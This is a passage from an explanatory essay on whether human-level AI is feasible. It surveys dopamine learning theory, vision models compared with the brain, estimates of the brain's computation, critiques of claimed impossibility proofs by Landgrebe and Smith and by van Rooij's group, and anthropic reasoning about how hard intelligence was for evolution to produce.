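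In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in monkeys. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they described fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. The neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the signal causes learning. They repeated Kamin's experiment but artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats learned about the second cue.

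Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) point out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that dopamine neurons fire very slowly at rest, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down. This makes their signal for disappointment weaker than their signal for a pleasant surprise. A computer can store negative numbers as easily as positive ones, so an engineer can ignore this detail of the brain's implementation.

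*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how ideas about learning passed from animal psychology to computer science and only then to neuroscience. When programmers used temporal difference learning to train a program to play backgammon at master level, they did not know that dopamine neurons did anything similar.

The theory does not explain everything about dopamine. Many dopamine neurons do not follow the equation, and dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that dopamine neurons in rats respond to cues that the rats had never experienced with a reward but whose value they could infer. Dopamine also contributes to learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers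 either to improve the theory significantly or to abandon it. Temporal difference learning would still work in machines even if brains turned out not to use it.

### Artificial networks and the visual cortex

In vision, ideas first passed from neuroscience to engineering. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in the visual cortex each respond to edges in one small part of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima in 1980 and Yann LeCun's group in 1989 built artificial networks with a similar structure. In these convolutional networks, each unit receives input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. A network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere, and it has far fewer weights to learn. Later layers combine edges into shapes and objects.

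In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet transformed computer vision. About a year later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed the same pictures to monkeys and to convolutional networks trained only to recognise objects. They could use the activity of the networks' units to predict how neurons responded in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted these responses better. It seemed that engineers might reverse engineer vision just by improving object recognition.

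Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that that trend has ended. As networks became more accurate, they predicted the neurons' responses better, until they could correctly label about 70 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the responses. More accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outscored people, predicted the responses no better than a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of each picture that helped them recognise the object. As networks passed human accuracy, they relied more on other parts, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

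For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, because existing networks differ in many ways at once. As computation increased, the match to neurons levelled off at about 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The match to behaviour, meaning which objects the networks and the primates confused, kept improving, but slowly. Their fitted curve implies that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

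These results count against the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's claim in *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) that only a machine structured like a brain can match human abilities. Some networks have surpassed people at labelling photographs while becoming less like the visual cortex. But labelling photographs is only a small part of what people do with their eyes, so Zador could still be right about the rest. The divergence is also not inevitable, because networks matched the neurons better when Linsley and colleagues trained them to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do.

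### Predicting a mouse's visual responses

More recently, neuroscientists have borrowed from AI the idea of a foundation model, a network trained on so much data that it can adapt to a new task with little more. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained the shared part of such a network on the activity of about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortices of eight mice, which watched more than 900 minutes of natural video in total. They then kept the shared part fixed and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.

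The model predicted neurons' responses to kinds of images it had not been trained on, including moving dots and visual noise. After training on 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video, it scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches, where 1 is the highest score possible given the noise in the recordings. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well. For the neurons most strongly tuned to orientation, the model's prediction of their preferred angle typically differed from the measured angle by 4 degrees.

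The model covers only parts of the visual system in mice that are watching passively. Like the networks trained on worm recordings, it is a simulation and not an emulation, so a scientist who wants to know the cortex's procedure still has to work out how the model produces its answers. That should be easier than studying the cortex directly, since researchers can run as many experiments on the model as they like.

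### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists usually cannot check whether their methods explain the brain correctly, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Other people had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated starting up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

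Engineers explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small data stores). The adding circuit consists of one-bit adders, each made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. None of the methods revealed this hierarchy.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
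| Analysing the wiring | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games; some others stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game; each is part of a general circuit such as an adder |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors with strong tuning | Those transistors had no direct role in setting brightness |
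| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences between circuits | Other influences that certainly exist |
| Reducing all the activity to a few patterns | The clock signal, and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

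Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip is very different from a brain. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and a brain can often compensate for damage. The three games were also a poor choice for isolating functions, since each uses many of the chip's circuits at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors might have been more informative. But in other ways the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, because it is small and free of noise, and the researchers could record or change anything in it.

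Some neuroscientists accepted the criticism. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), a paper on tinnitus, agrees that none of the methods explained how the chip works. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends testing methods and theories on systems that people fully understand. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues made the related argument that neuroscientists should analyse behaviour carefully before looking for the neurons that produce it.

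Research on dopamine followed that order. Psychologists and computer scientists had already worked out the equation, so Schultz and his colleagues could recognise it in their recordings. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that someone who understood binary numbers might be able to find an adder in the chip. Their experiment is therefore evidence against relying on ever larger datasets to reveal the brain's methods, but not against testing specific ideas about those methods.

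The chip also shows that people can sometimes copy a system without understanding it. The simulated chip ran the games correctly from its wiring alone, but this did not explain how it worked. *How Brains Are Built* (Granger, 2017) starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not build, but being able to build something is not enough to understand it.

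### What the size of the genome implies

The size of the human genome suggests that the principles behind the brain are much simpler than its wiring. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Zador compares this with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. Specifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

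The genome must therefore encode rules for growing a brain and for learning. Such rules can be very short. For example, a grid of any size can be specified by connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours. Real neurons find their partners partly through molecules on one another's surfaces, and the cortex seems to repeat similar local circuits many times. The rules may also take up much less than the genome's 775 megabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8 per cent of the genome, or about 60 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

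But a short description can be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, yet nobody could find it by trying every possibility. Scientists have had a nearly complete human genome since 2003 but still cannot use it to work out how a brain will be wired.

The count also omits the cell that reads the genome. A fair measure of a compressed file's size would include the program needed to expand it. A fertilised egg supplies the molecules that read DNA and make proteins from it, and the proteins then fold according to the laws of chemistry. Nobody knows how many bits this would add. Much of it can't be specific to brains, because yeast cells have similar machinery. But an engineer working with silicon has no cell or embryo and would need substitutes for whatever they contribute. The genome also contains nothing that a person learns after conception, so its size limits only what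 people inherit.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small "genome" can produce a capable network. The genome was itself a small network that took the labels of any two neurons in a larger network and output the strength of the connection between them. With about 2,000 adjustable numbers, it generated roughly 600,000 connections. The larger network then recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits without further training, compared with about 98 per cent for a network trained in the usual way.

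This confirms that a short rule can encode an inherited skill, but the rule was hard to find. Shuvaev and colleagues found it by repeatedly training the large network and compressing the result. They also specified the number of layers and neurons separately, so the 2,000 numbers did not completely describe the network. The inherited connections did not make the network better at learning in general. When the researchers trained it to recognise clothes instead of digits, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started with random connections.

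### How much computation a brain needs

Even with the right program, people would need a fast enough computer to run it. Carlsmith (2020) estimated the speed required in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, giving his answers in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second).

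The mechanistic method estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and neurons fire on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ impulses each second. If modelling the effect of each impulse takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this range plausible, though he thinks the reasons to believe the true figure is lower are stronger than the reasons to believe it is higher.

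The functional method starts with a part of the nervous system whose work a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. In 1997, Moravec used the retina to estimate that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions per second to match the retina and about 10¹⁴ to match a whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. Some network models of retinal neurons also imply much higher figures.

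The limit method relies on a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Because the brain uses so little power, Carlsmith thinks matching it is unlikely to take more than about 10²¹ FLOP/s, although he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. He discusses it only briefly because he had not checked the existing estimates.

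Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

Some later work suggests higher estimates. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London reported that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. If the brain's abilities depended on all that detail, 100 operations per impulse would be far too few. Scaling up Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates for a mouse brain by the number of neurons gives about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain. But those estimates are for emulating the brain, which may take much more computation than performing the same tasks.

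Yudkowsky made a more basic criticism in 2021, arguing that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much an AI system will need, because the system will work differently. Carlsmith partly agrees. He says the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's, and he estimates how much computation would be enough, not the minimum required.

### Why a fast computer is not enough

Computers had already passed Carlsmith's central estimate when he published it. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the whole mechanistic range, but no one knew how to program it to do everything a person can. Since about 2022, single AI chips have reached roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic. The hardware also needs enough memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in his brain simulation,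 so his computer had to generate them again at every time step.

A faster computer runs a given program sooner, but it doesn't determine which program to run. Trying every possible program would not work, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of just 1,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Machine learning avoids this blind search by repeatedly adjusting a network's weights in whatever direction improves its score. This turns computation and data into a program that nobody knew how to write.

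Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Training also requires a way to score the results. The Go program AlphaGo Zero could learn from about five million games against itself because the rules of Go determine who has won. There is no equally quick and reliable way to score a scientific theory or a piece of medical advice.

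We therefore can't infer how much computation it would take to find a human-level system from the FLOP/s needed to run one. If the computation needed to find one grew too fast with task difficulty, the search would be intractable on any computer.

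## Two claimed proofs that human-level AI cannot be built

Some critics claim to have proved that nobody will ever build human-level AI. Two of their arguments accept that the brain is physical and don't rely on a soul or new physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical models that such a system would need. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning human-like behavior from examples would take an impossible amount of computation.

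### Why a mind might resist modelling

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, first made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025). They reason that a computer can only run algorithms and that algorithms implement mathematical models. On their view, people therefore could not build human-level AI without an adequate model of whatever produces human intelligence, even if they had faster computers.

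Landgrebe and Smith contrast "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, with complex systems. A complex system constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts influence one another, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts. It also evolves, so nobody can fix the range of its possible states in advance. They count every organism as a complex system, along with the natural and social world. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes, which is not enough for a machine to converse or adapt to a new situation as people do.

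William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who also works at Buffalo, reviewed the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He objects that "nobody can model the brain" could mean either that mathematicians know of no method that would work or that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert that none could exist, and compare their claim with the proof that no program can solve the halting problem. That proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Landgrebe and Smith derive none from the assumption that someone has modelled a brain.

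The book appeals partly to the authority of the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman, who it says ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport replies that early humans could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that the book cites a textbook on complex systems which describes such systems as algorithmic and denies that they are incomprehensible.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

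The 2026 essay sets out what Landgrebe and Smith call the formal core of their argument, which concerns a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one example of it for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many examples at once. One die rolled a million times averages about 3.5, and so do a million dice rolled once each. For a quantity *X*(*t*) that changes over time, this means that

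(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* → ∞

The left side is the average over time in a single run, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible runs. A process is non-ergodic if its time average never converges, or if it has some chance of converging to a different value. What an observer sees then depends on where the process started and what has happened to it since.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player tosses a fair coin and multiplies her money by 1.5 for heads or by 0.6 for tails. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player gets about as many tails as heads in the long run, and one of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

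If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails ends with 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average. Only about 14 per cent of players finish with more than they started with.

The gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, because anyone who knows the two factors and the odds can calculate the probability of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith say the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they believe lack recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on those patterns being absent, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish. Human life has many such patterns, from grammar to the symptoms of appendicitis, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models mostly get syntax right.

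### Learning from the past

They connect ergodicity to AI through the theory of machine learning. A network learns from *n* examples, each pairing a situation *x* with a correct response *y*. Training adjusts the network *f* to reduce its average error on those examples,

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where ℓ measures how bad each response is. Its builders really care about *R*(*f*), the expected error in the situations that the network will meet in use. The standard proofs that a low *R̂* implies a low *R* assume that both sets of situations come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour never supplies such a distribution, so success in training and testing guarantees nothing about the future.

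Non-ergodicity alone doesn't have this effect. In Peters's gamble the odds are the same in every round, so a program with data from a thousand rounds can estimate the odds for the next one very well. Its estimate would be unreliable only if the odds changed. Human environments do change, sometimes abruptly, and trained systems often fail when that happens.

But a system may still succeed without a guarantee. Doctors who trained before COVID-19 had no statistical guarantee that their training would apply to it. They could still treat patients, because the disease resembled older ones in some ways and they could learn from the first cases. Everyone learns from a limited past and then meets new circumstances, so if that made intelligence impossible, people would not be intelligent either.

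Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain, unlike a machine, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. That seems to underrate how much preparation people get from evolution, childhood and school. They also describe their position as a strict form of materialism, so they have to attribute the brain's ability to a physical process and explain why no machine could contain a process that does the same thing.

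### A perfect simulation of one brain

The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle seems to offer a quick reply, since it implies that a universal quantum computer could simulate a brain perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is only a conjecture about physics, a point Deutsch would accept. They add that nobody could measure everything needed to specify the simulation: the forces among roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the exact quantum state of those particles, and the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

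This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Deutsch's principle shows how to build human-level AI, but it doesn't rule out a coarser model. If intelligence can survive the random noise in ion channels and synapses, a builder does not need the quantum state of every particle.

Landgrebe and Smith also say that even an exact simulation "would reproduce one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and could not predict an open environment. But a living person also follows a single trajectory and cannot predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a surgeon's brain, connected to cameras and robotic hands as good as her eyes and hands, would operate as well as she does, which is all that human-level AI requires.

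Their conclusion is therefore weaker than the phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests. In the essay, they accept that it might be possible in principle to simulate a brain, and deny only that anyone could obtain the model in practice.

### Acting well without a complete model

Even if nobody can model a brain completely, someone might still be able to build an intelligent machine. According to Rapaport, the book rules this out by assuming that emulating the human neurocognitive system in software is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. He objects that most AI researchers want a system that does what people do, and don't mind whether it works in the same way. People also differ from one another, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human range.

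Deep Blue beat Kasparov without containing a model of him. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that chess, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules. A human-level system would have to act well in an environment it could not predict.

The book argues that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its predictions deviate exponentially from reality. This matters less if an AI can keep observing the world and correcting its errors. Suppose a driver shuts her eyes, and the error in her estimate of her car's position doubles every second. After a minute, the error would be about 10¹⁸ times as large. If she looks once a second, and each look reduces the error to 10 centimetres, it never exceeds 20 centimetres. She doesn't have to predict the traffic a minute ahead. A thermostat, which is much simpler, keeps a room warm without any model of the weather or of the people who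 open the windows.

Engineers also build things they cannot model exactly. Rapaport points out that the book's own examples include steam engines and computers. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, and Rapaport thinks the important question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. He adds that any useful model has to leave things out. An agent that tried to consider everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that no ladder could reach the Moon and concludes that nobody can get there.

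They would probably answer that human intelligence needs the whole system. The essay notes that even partial disturbances of the brain, such as intoxication, impair it. But this shows only that a brain relies on its own parts. A petrol engine needs spark plugs, yet an electric motor does the same job without them.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that AI systems will fail on sequences of words absent from their training data, if evaluators keep renewing their tests and keep the questions out of that data. Taken literally, this is already false, because most long sentences are new and language models routinely give sensible answers to them. The prediction is more plausible if it refers to new kinds of problem, but only experiments can settle that. The essay discusses flawed benchmarks for several pages, then concedes that models make some progress on tests designed to avoid the flaws and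 that bad benchmarks don't show human-level AI to be impossible.

Their argument works better against people who think mathematics has already proved that neural networks are sufficient. The universal approximation theorems prove that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this does not show that training will find the right network. The theorems also assume that the function stays the same, whereas the right response to a situation may change. These are sound reasons to judge each system by how well it performs on unfamiliar tasks.

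### The problem of learning to act like a person

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues allow that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person may exist. They address the problem of finding it. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who searches for such a program under ideal conditions. She can sample human behaviour at will and use any learning method. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it.

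Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. Random choice would score |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The margin ε(*n*) can be very small, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

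Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in any given situation, so random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.1 per cent of the time. Her method needs only a similarly small chance of finding such a program on each attempt.

The paper's main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that even this task is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the real task must be at least as hard, and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys" of human cognition. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning. *AI and ML*, a post to the Humanist discussion group, quotes the paper as describing the task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". The theorem therefore challenges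 the claim that people can build human-level AI in practice.

### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a fast method for one problem would provide a fast method for another. The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies a source of examples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to tell which. In outline, the reduction runs as follows:

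1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance source. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give the examples to her method.
3. If a perfect short program exists, her method has some chance of returning a program that beats guessing. If no short program beats guessing, the method cannot return one.
4. Run the method many times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
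5. Ingenia's method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

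Without one, the time needed can grow very quickly. If it doubles with each extra bit, a method that takes one second for 50 bits takes about 36 million years for 100.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof goes wrong at step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that Ingenia's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but step 2 gives it data from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those other sources. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

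The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such source, which is how the appendix to the paper by van Rooij and colleagues defines the task. But then the theorem shows only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, reported on a talk where van Rooij presented the theorem. The report says that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The paper's abstract omits this qualification.

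Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the same proof to recognising the photographs in ImageNet. The mathematics stays the same because the proof uses no facts about people. It would therefore show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, but AlexNet did it in 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

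Machine-learning researchers call the assumptions built into a learning method its inductive biases. The biases of convolutional networks, for example, suit pictures. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find biases good enough for learning everything people do, but says nobody has proved that they won't.

Theorems about intractability usually concern the hardest cases of a problem. For example, the satisfiability problem is to decide whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. It is NP-hard in general, but a fast method always works if each condition involves at most two variables. So the hardness of the general problem doesn't show that a particular list is hard to check.

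*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that complexity theory mainly describes how hard it is to solve every case of a problem as the problem grows without limit. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website gwern.net, similarly argues that such results leave out constant factors and extra resources. In 2006, for example, researchers found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 points, although finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general. Critics of the Ingenia Theorem have to argue that human behaviour has structure that a learner can use. They cannot simply add that an approximate solution would be enough, because the theorem covers programs that do only slightly better than chance.

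### Whether people do anything unlearnable

Guerzhoy reads van Rooij and her colleagues as suggesting that their theorem is more relevant to people because it covers only data that a computer can sample quickly. He replies that such data can still be quite unlike human behaviour. For instance, a computer can quickly calculate a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly predict the output from examples.

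A defender of the theorem could answer that people can calculate a hash function by hand too, so some human behaviour would be unlearnable. Guerzhoy responds that learning may become much easier if the examples include the person's intermediate steps, and that the training data may contain a program for the same calculation. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner's failure is unsurprising. A person who saw only the inputs and outputs could not work out the function either, so a machine that failed to do so could still be at human level.

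Children also give us reason to doubt that human behaviour is unlearnable, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that children inherit the right biases from evolution. They probably do, but the theorem doesn't show that a machine couldn't have equally useful biases.

If the usual assumptions about NP hold, the theorem does rule out a universal learner, a method that could quickly learn any efficiently computable behaviour from examples. More data and faster chips would not change that. Anyone who expects machine learning to reach human level therefore needs evidence that particular methods suit the tasks people do. But the theorem covers only learning from examples of behaviour, so it does not apply to an emulation, which would draw on the brain's wiring, or to AlphaGo Zero, which needed no examples of human play.

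A valid proof that nothing could feasibly produce a human-level system would have to be consistent with the existence of people. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that anyone who thinks nothing could feasibly produce such a system, but accepts that people arose by physical processes, must believe either that NP-hard problems have fast solutions after all or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Such an event can't be ruled out, because only places where it happened would contain anyone to wonder about it. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, adopts roughly this view and concludes that people would have to reverse engineer the brain to create superhuman intelligence.

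Guerzhoy's point about hard cases suggests another possible explanation, that producing a human-level system is one of the easier cases of a problem that is intractable in general. How evolution produced people, and how long it took, gives some evidence about which of these explanations is right.

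## What the evolution of intelligence shows about its difficulty

Mutation and natural selection produced the human brain without foresight. Moravec and Chalmers both infer that people, who can plan, should be able to produce something comparable. Chalmers's premises are that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do this, people probably can too, before long. This argument goes further than the existence proof because the brain's origin seems to show that even an unintelligent search can find the right arrangement of matter.

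Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. The first is that if blind evolution produced intelligence, workable designs for it can't be extremely rare or well hidden, so engineers should find one by some method. The second is that engineers could repeat what natural selection did by running artificial evolution fast enough on computers.

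Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce. The version about difficulty also assumes that engineers can solve any problem that wasn't extremely hard for evolution, which requires separate evidence about engineers. Someone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution can't solve wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. The version about artificial evolution needs a premise about computing power instead of one about engineers.

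### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, which evolves on most planets that have life. In the other, human intelligence takes extraordinary luck to evolve and appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, everyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. If Earth was the one lucky planet, engineers who repeated its history on a computer would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

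Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

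Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because the class has members either way. A number from 1 to 10 is certain after heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so if you see one, the odds become 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

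Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two effects cancel, so the probability of heads is one half.

The rules also lead to different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the observation that intelligence evolved on our planet favours neither scenario, because every member of the class observes the same about their own planet, however rarely intelligence evolves. Under SIA, the observation favours the easy scenario by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that scenario produces so many more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one,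 a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

SIA would save the evolutionary argument, but with almost no use of biology. It also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like them must become certain of it. Some defenders accept that, but it is a good reason not to base the case for human-level AI on SIA. A weakness of SSA is that its results can depend on the choice of reference class. For instance, if the class contains only people in the first ten rooms, you learn nothing about the coin from your room number.

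In the preprint *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a third rule. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of being that person out of all observers. More observers make the first probability larger and the second smaller, so population size cancels out. They argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question.

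Suppose there are *N* suitable planets, and each has a probability *p* of producing observers. On this rule, our existence supports each value of *p* in proportion to

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

which is the chance that at least one planet produces observers. The expression is close to 1 for any *p* well above 1/*N*, so our existence counts only against values so low that the universe would probably be empty. If there were 10²⁴ suitable planets, we could reject odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ but not one in 10²⁰. In an infinite universe we could not reject either. Brewer and colleagues also calculate what happens without the second probability. Someone who started with very little idea of how common life is would then conclude, just from existing, that there is a 99.9 per cent chance that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

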